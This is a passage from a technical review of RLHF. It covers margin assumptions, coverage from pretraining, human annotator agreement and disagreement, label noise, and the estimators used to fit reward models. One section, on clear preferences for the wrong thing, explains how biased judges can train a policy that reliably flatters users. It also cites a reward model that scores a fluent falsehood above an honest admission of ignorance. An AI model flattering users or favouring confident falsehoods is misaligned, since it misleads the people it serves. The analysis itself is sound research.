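3. Any two distinct rules disagree on some share of prompts. With finitely many rules, there is a smallest such share, $\delta$. Each disagreement costs at least $h$, so the average regret is either zero or at least $h\delta$.

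A candidate with regret of at least $h\delta$ predicts the judges' choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount. The chance that it still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so these chances add up to a finite total. The KL penalty also matters because it keeps every response in the data.

Kang derives the separation between zero and positive average regret by assuming a gap on every prompt, which is the strongest form of the margin condition. Kang defends this assumption with a claim about human judges, that they may not reliably notice smaller differences.

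The assumption is more restrictive than it appears. Suppose we can gradually turn any candidate reward into any other without leaving the class, as we can with a neural network whose parameters may take any value within fixed limits. The first step of the proof implies that the chosen responses never change as we do this, so every candidate picks the same responses and there is nothing left to learn about which response is best. The theorem is therefore useful only for classes that fall into separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate rewards.

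The bound can also be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, Kang's formula gives a total more than ten billion times the largest possible loss on a single prompt.

Kang's simulation does much better than that. With six possible responses, total regret levelled off after roughly 100 rounds at each of three penalty strengths. With a fixed dataset, an exponential curve fitted the fall in regret better than a $1/n$ curve ($R^2$ of 0.88 against 0.66, on a log scale). But Kang searched for a problem with a gap of at least 0.2 on every prompt and accepted the 47th candidate. Its average gap was 1.9, which corresponds to a winning probability of 87%. The simulation therefore shows fast learning with clear preferences. Repeating it on problems full of near-ties would show whether the gap is necessary. (The fitted class breaks the theorem's gap assumption, as Kang acknowledges,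 so the gap in the true reward may be what matters.)

### A head start from pretraining

If a reference model gives a good response 20% of the time, ten samples will include at least one good response 89% of the time. If it does so once in a thousand times, the figure is 1%. In the first case, the comparisons only have to teach the model which of its existing responses to favour. (This also requires that good responses be easier to recognise than to produce, which is a separate claim.)

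Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise for Best-of-N, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Take a target policy that does the task well. Their measure is the probability that a response drawn from that policy is at least $N$ times less likely under the pretrained model:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{target}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

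A low value means good coverage. The reward that Best-of-N loses relative to the target policy is provably of the same order as this probability, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for the method to work. The result assumes a reliable reward of 0 or 1, such as a check on a mathematical answer.

They also explain why pretraining would provide coverage. Next-token prediction heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to text that does occur, so it discourages the gaps that would make Best-of-N fail. In their theory, coverage improves faster with data than the usual measure of fit does, and it does not necessarily get worse as responses get longer.

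In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data source kept improving during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage better predicted whether at least one of $N$ attempts would succeed. This is good evidence that coverage matters for selection, but the experiment involved no human comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work closer to RLHF, in which picking the best of several reference-model responses rivalled well-tuned PPO on open-ended conversation.

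In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show how coverage limits learning from comparisons. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class has known features and contains the best penalised policy. They define error as the learned policy's distance from that best policy. With $n$ comparisons of reference-model responses, the worst-case error of any estimator shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient that is larger when coverage is worse. In their hardest cases, $C$ grows exponentially with the distance between the reference model and the target, from about 150 at a distance of 5 to about 22,000 at a distance of 10.

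Online DPO can escape this by collecting each new batch from the latest policy. Once a batch is large enough relative to $C$, the updated policy has better coverage and makes the next batch more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that the error then falls exponentially with the number of rounds, with no margin condition. At a fixed batch size, this exponential decline must eventually level off because each vote gives only limited information about a reward gap, so the main gain is a quick escape from poor coverage. In their language model experiments, online DPO beat the offline version and improved steadily from round to round.

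Coverage and clear preferences can both contribute to fast learning, since coverage determines whether good responses appear in the comparisons and a clear preference makes them easier to identify once they do. The two explanations make different predictions when judges overwhelmingly prefer a response that the reference model almost never gives. If clear preferences were enough, RLHF would learn to produce that response from a modest number of comparisons between reference-model samples. If coverage is what limits learning, RLHF would fail with any estimator until someone added such responses to the data or started from a better pretrained model.

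## How clear and consistent are real human judgements?

Two people who compare the same pair of responses typically choose the same one 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Preferences are therefore moderately clear on average. But Luo and colleagues' theory depends on how many prompts are close to a tie, and we can infer almost nothing about that from the published agreement rates.

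### How often do judges agree?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), labellers chose between summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other on 72% of pairs. The researchers running the project agreed with each other about as often (73%), so carelessness is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and reached 95% on pairs they had discussed. For InstructGPT, agreement was 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% among a second group who did not.

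Agreement was lower for Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. This figure compares two different groups on only about 320 pairs, which the team suspected were harder than average. On the other hand, the dataset left out every comparison in which the crowdworker had only the weakest possible preference.

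Agreement depends on the question as well as the judges. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69% of pairs when asked which response was more helpful, and on 67% when asked which was safer. When they were asked for one overall preference, agreement fell to 62%, presumably because people weigh helpfulness and safety differently.

To convert these rates into winning probabilities, suppose every pair has the same winning probability $p$. Two judges agree when both choose the more popular response or both choose the other one, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

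| Data | Judges | Agreement | Winning probability if all pairs were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.83 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labellers with each other | 73% | 0.84 |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.75 |
| Chatbot answers, 2023, helpfulness only | Crowdworkers with each other | 69% | 0.81 |
| Chatbot answers, 2023, overall preference | Crowdworkers with each other | 62% | 0.74 |

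Many newer figures don't convert this way because the judges could also declare a tie. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students gave the same label to almost 80% of 300 Chinese-language pairs. In *SocialArena* (2026), which offered four labels, all three judges agreed on 39% of items and two of the three agreed on another 53%. On average, then, two judges agreed 57% of the time.

How ties are counted can greatly change the measured agreement between judges. When people compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two judges gave the same label 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one judge saw a tie and the other did not. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a similar result from Zheng and colleagues, who found agreement of about 63% with ties and 81% without them.

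The highest published agreement figures come from data that researchers had already filtered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more.) But three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept only the three labels that agreed best, then dropped any pair on which those three still differed widely. At least three of any five coin flips match, so selecting labels this way can make even random judgements look unanimous. HelpSteer3's six-point scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

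In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept every label instead, and measured a kappa of 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, and 0.27 for the MultiPref dataset. The HelpSteer2 figure isn't strictly comparable with 0.89, because they inferred preferences from separate scores for each response.

How strongly annotators state a preference may depend on who trained them. In HelpSteer3, one vendor's annotators mostly called a response "better", while another vendor's hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors' training may explain this, although the two groups also worked on different prompts.

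### What an agreement rate leaves out

When winning probabilities vary from pair to pair, the agreement rate is

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \tfrac12)^2\big]$$

The agreement rate between annotators depends only on the average squared distance between 1/2 and the probability that the more popular response wins a vote. An agreement rate of 73% means that the more popular response wins between 73% and 84% of votes on average, but the share of near-ties, where it wins with probability below 0.6, could be anywhere from zero to 56% of pairs.

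The table compares two extreme datasets that both produce 73% agreement. In one, every pair has one response that wins with probability 0.84. In the other, 54% of the pairs are coin tosses and judges are unanimous on the rest.

| | Every pair at 0.84 | 54% coin tosses, 46% unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 73% | 73% |
| Ten judges are unanimous | 17% | 46% |
| Ten judges split 5–5 or 6–4 | 6% | 35% |
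| Margin parameter $\alpha$ | as close to 1 as we like | 0 |

InstructGPT's agreement rate therefore fits the strongest margin condition and no margin condition equally well, although Luo and colleagues treat its data as an example of high consensus. If winning probabilities were evenly spread, as in their own example with $\alpha = 1/2$, the agreement rate would be 67%, well within the range of real datasets.

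When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which narrows the possibilities a little. Agreement would have stayed at 72% if labelers were either evenly split or unanimous on every pair, because pooling doesn't help in those cases, and it would have reached 78% if every pair were equally clear.

If we treat the researchers as additional labellers, the rise in agreement from 72% to 77% means that at most about 19% of the pairs were exact ties. The 72% figure alone would allow up to 56%. This is only suggestive, because the figures are uncertain by a few points, and a rise to only 75% would put the limit at 40%. The figures also exclude pairs on which the labeller or the researcher was indifferent.

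Repeated labelling would settle much more. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a dataset called Community Alignment with 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. HH-RLHF has one judge per prompt. Ten judges are enough to separate the two extreme datasets in the table, though not to measure $\alpha$ itself. (The judges in Community Alignment chose among four responses, so one would first have to convert their choices into comparisons of pairs.)

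Clarity also depends on the models that write the responses. Bai and colleagues' reward model correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between responses from their initial model, 70% when the responses were the best of several samples, and 67% when they came from models already trained with RLHF. The best possible predictor always names the more popular response, so these accuracies are lower limits on the average probability that a crowdworker chooses that response. Bai and colleagues conclude that better responses are harder to tell apart, although a falling lower limit doesn't prove that preferences became less clear. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly reports that even qualified people are often inconsistent when they compare complex, high-quality responses. Successful RLHF may therefore make the next round of preference data less clear.

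### Is a flagged label an error?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates label noise directly using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset drawn from online forums, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

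These percentages appear to be shares of single responses labelled "chosen" or "rejected", so they probably don't mean that 39% of HH-RLHF's comparisons are wrong. Pan and colleagues' method evaluates each response separately, and they list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, nearly twice the 169,352 comparisons that Zhang, Milli and colleagues count in the dataset.

A "chosen" or "rejected" label is hard to predict from the response alone, even when the label is correct, because it depends on the other response in the pair. Suppose we draw two responses at random from the same range of quality, and a perfect judge always picks the better one. A response at the 60th percentile then wins 60% of the time. The best possible guess is "chosen" for every response above the median and "rejected" for every response below it, but this guess contradicts 25% of the labels even though they are all correct.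 Cleanlab would flag fewer than 25%, because it requires some confidence before flagging a label, but ordinary disagreement between judges would raise the share.

The three datasets with low estimates all contain scores for individual responses, which a classifier can predict without seeing another response. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses a person chose. The large difference between its estimate and theirs may therefore reflect the form of the labels more than their accuracy.

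Comparing judgements with a classifier's predictions also can't separate mistakes from sincere disagreement. In the sky example, a good classifier would predict that the short answer wins, so the 27% of judges who sincerely prefer the long answer would all contradict it.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a method that requires several judges per pair and estimates how often each judge departs from an inferred true preference. The method avoids penalising judges who happened to receive many ambiguous pairs. But it still assumes that each pair has one true answer, so a person who consistently holds a minority preference would look unreliable.

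### Why do judges disagree?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if judges preferred opposite responses and at least one judge had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. (The match with the 39% flagged in HH-RLHF is a coincidence.) Judges strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

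They then classified small samples of these pairs by hand, allowing several causes for each.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so judges wouldn't agree even if they were more careful.

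The "errors" row is closest to what people usually mean by label noise, since some judges may have missed a false statement that others noticed. Multiplying its values by the share of diverging pairs suggests that errors contribute to disagreement on 5% to 6% of all pairs in each dataset. This figure leaves out cases where all the judges of a pair missed the same error.

People also disagree because their values differ, but a dataset may hide this if it lacks the responses that would divide them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. Yet when the researchers sampled sets of four ordinary responses from a language model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response that leaned towards traditional values, or none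 that emphasised security over self-expression.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. With so few repeats, the overall figure is uncertain by at least 11 points, and it counts a switch to "about the same" as a change. Still, stable tastes can't explain all disagreement, because people would then nearly always repeat their own choices.

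The standard model, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out, does not distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. A response can have a 0.7 probability of winning because 30% of people firmly prefer the other one, or because each person's choice varies from one time to the next. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic part. Learning that part would require data on who made each judgement.

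### What if a judge has no preference?

Judges have to choose a response even when they don't care which is better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels come from such choices. They draw on decades of survey research in which the same people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart.

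They looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 57% of these cases the person had no real preference. One person, for example, scored a model's polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attributed another 32% to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

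The 57% covers only 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues selected because they were inconsistent, so it doesn't estimate the share of all labels that lack a preference. In the wider PRISM sample of 683 near-identical exchanges that the same person scored twice, the two scores differed by 15 points or more 20% of the time. Scores are also less stable than choices. Someone who becomes more generous and gives a response 60 one day and 80 the next could still prefer it to the same alternative both times.

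Pooled judgements can also carry a signal even when many individual ones don't, which is a good reply to the general argument. If half the judges choose at random and 80% of the others prefer A, then A still wins 65% of the votes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, this can count as a weak preference and training on it can be reasonable.

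HH-RLHF provides some evidence that pooling works. Bai and colleagues trained their largest reward model on crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness data predicted winning probabilities that closely matched how often responses actually won, even though each pair had only one vote.

Pooling judgements fails when the errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and found that the less consistent half of the judges rated prompts 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistent judges err towards permissiveness. But random answers could have a similar effect, because they average about 50 on a 100-point scale and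 would lower the ratings of very harmful prompts. Nobody has yet shown that removing these judges produces a better reward model.

The judges' state could also cause a shared error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that if stressful working conditions push most judges towards the same kind of answer, collecting more votes will not remove the effect, even if the judges work independently. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis, but there are no measurements yet.

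### Clear preferences for the wrong thing

Consistent judges can still be wrong about what makes a response good. Suppose the short answer about the blue sky is better by 1 unit of reward, but judges are impressed by length and give the long answer a bonus of 4. The long answer then appears better by 3, so about 95% of judges choose it, and agreement between judges rises from 61% to 91%. The data are clearer than before, but a model trained on them learns to prefer the worse answer.

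Real judges make errors of this kind. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that earlier work found an overall preference for longer responses, but length is the most common source of disagreement in their own data. A bias can therefore shift the average judgement even when individual judges disagree.

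Bai and colleagues' reward models also scored a fluent but subtly false account of US elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. This is weaker evidence about the human judges, because researchers wrote the example and it differed from the model-written responses in the training data.

AI judges show even more clearly that labels can be consistent without being accurate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two language models gave the same label 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model predicted users' strong preferences only 60% of the time, and it chose the personalised answer far more often than the users did. These were different models and tasks, but replacing human judges with AI ones could raise agreement without bringing the labels closer to what users want.

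This problem falls outside Luo and colleagues' theory, because they define the true reward as whatever generates the judges' choices. If nearly everyone prefers flattering answers, the margin condition can hold with a large $\alpha$, and a policy with low regret will reliably flatter people.

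## Does the method of fitting the reward model matter?

Two teams can fit reward models to the same comparisons and end up with policies that give different answers. This can happen even when judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and both teams assume the right kind of reward function.

### When a single vote decides

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features of a response. Maximum likelihood finds the right weights if the comparisons test every feature often enough. But they construct a case with four responses in which maximum likelihood keeps failing as the dataset grows.

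Their case is easy to restate using the question about the blue sky. A page of history lowers a response's true reward by 1, and an example raises it by 0.1.

| Response | True reward |
|---|---|
| Plain, with an example | 0.1 |
| Plain | 0 |
| History, with an example | −0.9 |
| History | −1 |

Judges compare the two history responses with each other thousands of times, which gives an accurate weight for the example. They compare the plain response with the history response only once. That one vote has to settle the weight on history, and 27% of judges would choose history. If one of them casts it, maximum likelihood gives history the largest positive weight it is allowed, about 1.4 under Zhu and colleagues' limits, when the true weight is −1. The policy then adds history to its answers and loses at least 1 unit of reward. Expected regret is therefore at least 0.27, and further comparisons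 of the two history responses do nothing to lower it. (The published proof gives a more cautious floor of 0.1.)

Pessimistic maximum likelihood uses the same votes differently. It keeps every set of weights that fits the comparisons about as well as the best one does, and scores each response by the lowest reward that any of them gives it:

$$r_{\text{low}}(y) = \min_{w\in W}\; w\cdot\big(\phi(y)-\phi(y_0)\big)$$

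Here $\phi(y)$ lists the response's features, $W$ is the set of weights the method keeps, and $y_0$ is a reference response, in this case the plain one. One vote is too little data to rule out a large negative weight on history, so both responses with history score below zero. Ten thousand comparisons determine the example's weight to within about 0.04, so the plain response with an example scores above zero and the method chooses it.

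Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret of this method shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the data cover the best response. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Their definition of coverage doesn't require judges to have seen the best response. Here the judges never compared it with anything, but their comparisons of other responses tested its one distinguishing feature.

Pessimism does worse when the responses with little data are good. Suppose history raised the reward by 1 instead. The pessimistic policy would still avoid it and lose 1 unit of reward every time, while the maximum likelihood policy would do so only when the single vote was wrong, which happens 27% of the time. The guarantee would not apply in this case because the data would not cover the best response. Pessimism is still a sensible default, because training a policy to maximise a fitted reward favours responses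 whose reward is overestimated.

A neural network has no simple set $W$ to search, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty plays a similar role in practice. The penalty is an imperfect substitute because, if the reference model mostly produced the history responses, it would pull the policy towards them even though the comparisons contain enough information to favour a plain answer with an example.

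Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs to fit InstructGPT's reward model. If judges rank according to the natural extension of Bradley–Terry, splitting rankings and fitting each one whole converge to the same reward, but fitting them whole gives less variable estimates in large samples. Zhu and colleagues' upper bounds on the error favor splitting instead, probably because one proof is looser than the other, so such bounds are a poor guide to which estimator is better.

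### Does a reward model have to predict votes?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) call a fitted reward "order-consistent" if it ranks every pair of responses the same way the true reward does (*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on Bradley–Terry models). Any strictly increasing function of the true reward meets this definition.

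This allows a simpler loss. A function that labels single responses as winners or losers handles a comparison correctly if it labels the chosen response a winner and the rejected one a loser. Its chance of getting a comparison wrong is at most the sum of its chances of mislabelling each response, so a function that rarely mislabels single responses rarely fails on pairs. In practice, one trains any binary classifier to distinguish all the chosen responses from all the rejected ones, and uses its log-odds as the reward.

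Those log-odds estimate how likely a response is to beat a randomly drawn opponent. Better responses are more likely to win, so the ranking stays the same, but the gaps between scores shrink. Suppose half the opponents of the two original sky answers have a true reward of 2 and half have −2. A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 45%, so the classifier's scores for them differ by 0.43, while their true rewards differ by 1. Choosing the top-scoring response still gives A. But a KL-penalised policy with $\beta = 0.5$ gives A 37% of the time instead of 65%. A lower $\beta$ would make up the difference.

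The classifier preserves the order of the rewards only if responses are paired at random. Suppose an excellent response (reward 2) is always paired with an even better one (reward 3), and a mediocre response (reward 0) with a terrible one (reward −2). The excellent response wins 27% of the time and the mediocre one 88%, so the classifier scores the mediocre one higher. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this error because it takes into account which response each one was compared with.

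Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in over 12,000 training runs. They generated responses with six base models, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and used existing reward models as judges. They tested six noise levels, with between 5% and 38% of labels wrong, and 40,000 comparisons in each dataset. The reward models they trained were small networks or decision trees that took a numerical summary of each response as input. To test each one, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses and scored its choice with the judge's reward.

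The classifiers generally did better. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the noise increased. At a fixed noise level, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues plot these differences but don't quantify them.

The result is surprising because Sun and colleagues generated the labels from a Bradley–Terry model, yet the loss that matches this model did worse than a classification loss that ignores which responses were compared with each other. They used one default configuration for each kind of model without tuning, so the ranking may partly reflect those settings. Still, if the rough conversion from agreement rates to winning probabilities is right, between 16% and 26% of human labels go against the majority, which is within the range where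 the classifiers did better. The test measures only whether responses are ordered correctly, so it doesn't show which loss suits a KL-penalised policy.

The choice of pairs could matter more than the choice of loss. When both responses to each prompt came from the middle of a ranking of ten, the reward models often failed to improve the chosen responses. Comparing responses to different prompts largely fixed this.

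Their theoretical guarantee for order consistency also relies on clear preferences. It ensures the right order on just under 80% of pairs if judges pick the better response at least 97% of the time on almost all pairs.

### What if no reward explains the votes?

Judges may not follow the Bradley–Terry model at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what maximum likelihood converges to in that case. Apart from constants, the loss equals

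$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,P(A\succ B\mid x)\;\Big\|\;\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)\Big]$$

With unlimited data, the method therefore finds the reward whose predicted winning probabilities come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that judges compare often.

That weighting can decide which response ranks first. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every response the same reward. Now suppose the reference model writes B 69% of the time and A and C about 15% each. Then 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and 10% between A and C. The best fit now ranks A first and predicts that 80% of judges prefer A to C, although 80% prefer C to A.

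*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that cycles can arise because people attend to different qualities in different comparisons. They can also arise when every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) lists such disagreement as one source of misspecification. Some methods can handle cycles, but according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), they effectively give up on reward modelling.

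Milder violations of the Bradley–Terry model do less damage. Suppose three responses are spaced 1 unit apart on a line and judges follow the Thurstone model. Votes on neighbouring responses imply Bradley–Terry gaps of about 1.67 each, so the outer two should be about 3.3 apart, but votes on that pair imply 3.8. The fitted gaps can't match all the votes exactly, but they still rank the responses correctly.

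Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the theory in a simulation. They altered Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the estimated reward approached the best-fitting one, with its error falling from 0.25 to 0.07, about as much as with unaltered preferences. The predicted winning probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for unaltered preferences, because even the best-fitting reward could not reproduce the altered preferences.

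They also warn that Bradley–Terry may not fit the preferences in a dataset built by editing bad responses into good ones. The model is appropriate if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses arise independently of each other, and editing one into the other violates this condition.

The pairs that judges compare should also resemble the pairs the reward model will be used on. Pukdee and colleagues used the same estimator to train a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested all four models on UltraFeedback. Accuracy varied by eight points with the choice of training data: 74% with HH-RLHF, 75% with PKU-SafeRLHF, 78% with SHP and 82% with UltraFeedback's own training data. SHP came second although its fitted reward gaps were the smallest, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to better coverage of the differences that mattered in the test.

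### What do robust estimators guarantee?

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aim to make a misspecified reward model less sensitive to chance. They first train a more flexible helper model to predict preferences. They then take the usual loss, subtract the loss expected under the helper model on the recorded pairs, and add the loss expected under it on fresh pairs from the reference model. The two adjustments cancel on average, but together they reduce the effect of which pairs happened to end up in the dataset.

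Their main theorem splits expected regret into a part from misspecification and a part from sampling noise. Their method reduces only the second, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ anyway. In the cycle example, the method would still rank A first. If the reward model is correctly specified, the method has no advantage in large samples.

In tests on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the method's responses won 77% to 81% of comparisons with those of the baselines. The method used a second model and extra responses in addition to the same votes, which may help explain why the improvement is larger than noise reduction alone would suggest.

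Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, do not assume a known curve relating reward gaps to winning probabilities. Their algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, has judges compare batches of output from the old and new versions, and moves the policy towards whichever version wins. It uses only the judgment of which version is better, so the exact curve doesn't matter. They prove that the policy approaches a point where no small change would improve it noticeably, up to a limit set by how well judges can tell two batches apart. That point may not be the best policy overall.

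Even this method depends on clear preferences. Part of its error is proportional to $N^{-1/4}$ divided by the slope of the curve at a tie, where $N$ is the number of batches compared at each step. If judges were half as sensitive to small differences, it would need 16 times as many batches to keep this part of the error the same. The method also assumes that a true reward exists, so it does not solve the problem of cyclic preferences.

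*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that when judges belong to groups with different tastes, no fitting method can identify the groups from pairwise votes alone. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

### Labels that record degree

Judges can also report how strong their preference is. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't account for ties or degrees of preference, so developers have modified it. For stronger preferences, Llama 2 required a larger reward gap, and HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by up to three. Others convert the levels to win probabilities, such as 95% for "significantly better".

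Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replace these patches with ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. The reward gap, plus some logistic noise, falls somewhere on a line, and thresholds divide the line into the seven levels. If $s$ is the gap and a level lies between thresholds $a$ and $b$, its probability is

$$P(\text{level}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

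Training fits the thresholds together with the reward model. Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on either side of zero. With a gap of 1, as in the sky example, 24% of judges would call A slightly better, 26% better and 12% significantly better, while 20% would report a tie and 18% would prefer B.

If judges behave this way and the thresholds are known, one graded label measures a gap of 1 as precisely as 1.6 ordinary votes. At a gap of 4.6, where 99% of ordinary votes would go the same way, it is as precise as about 14 votes. Graded labels therefore recover much of the information that ordinary votes lose when preferences are very clear.

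The table compares the symmetric-threshold version with the best of the three patches in each setting. The figures are percentages on two benchmarks that test whether a reward model prefers the better response.

| Training data and base model | RM-Bench, best patch | RM-Bench, ordinal | RewardBench, best patch | RewardBench, ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
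| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 63.0 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.7 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.3 | 67.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

Ordinal regression scores higher than the best patch in seven of the twelve comparisons, and its average advantage over all twelve is 0.2 points. This is a demanding test, because nobody knows in advance which patch will do best. Compared with any single patch used throughout, its average advantage is between 1.8 and 4.3 points. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

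Afsharrad and colleagues also compared it with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, using Llama and HelpSteer2. Errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282. When the model was wrong, the average gap by which it preferred the worse response fell by 87%. The 87% figure is hard to interpret because the two losses can put rewards on different scales, and a model with smaller rewards automatically has smaller gaps. The scale of the rewards does not affect the number of errors.

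Adding thresholds after training works less well than learning them jointly with the reward model. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the patches, the best of them came within one level of the judge's label 49% of the time, compared with 73% for joint training. The data format and the estimator therefore have to change together, because an ordinal loss requires grades from the judges and a binary loss would discard them.

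### When does the choice change the policy?

If judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, responses are paired at random, and many comparisons cover every relevant difference, all these methods eventually give the same response the highest score, so a policy that always chooses that response would be the same under each. When one of these conditions fails, clearer preferences sometimes compensate and sometimes make the choice of method matter more.

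| Situation | What changes the policy | Effect of clearer preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rarely test an important feature | Pessimistic or ordinary maximum likelihood | The difference eventually shrinks. If history lowered the reward by 5 instead of 1, the expected regret of maximum likelihood would fall from 0.27 to 0.03. |
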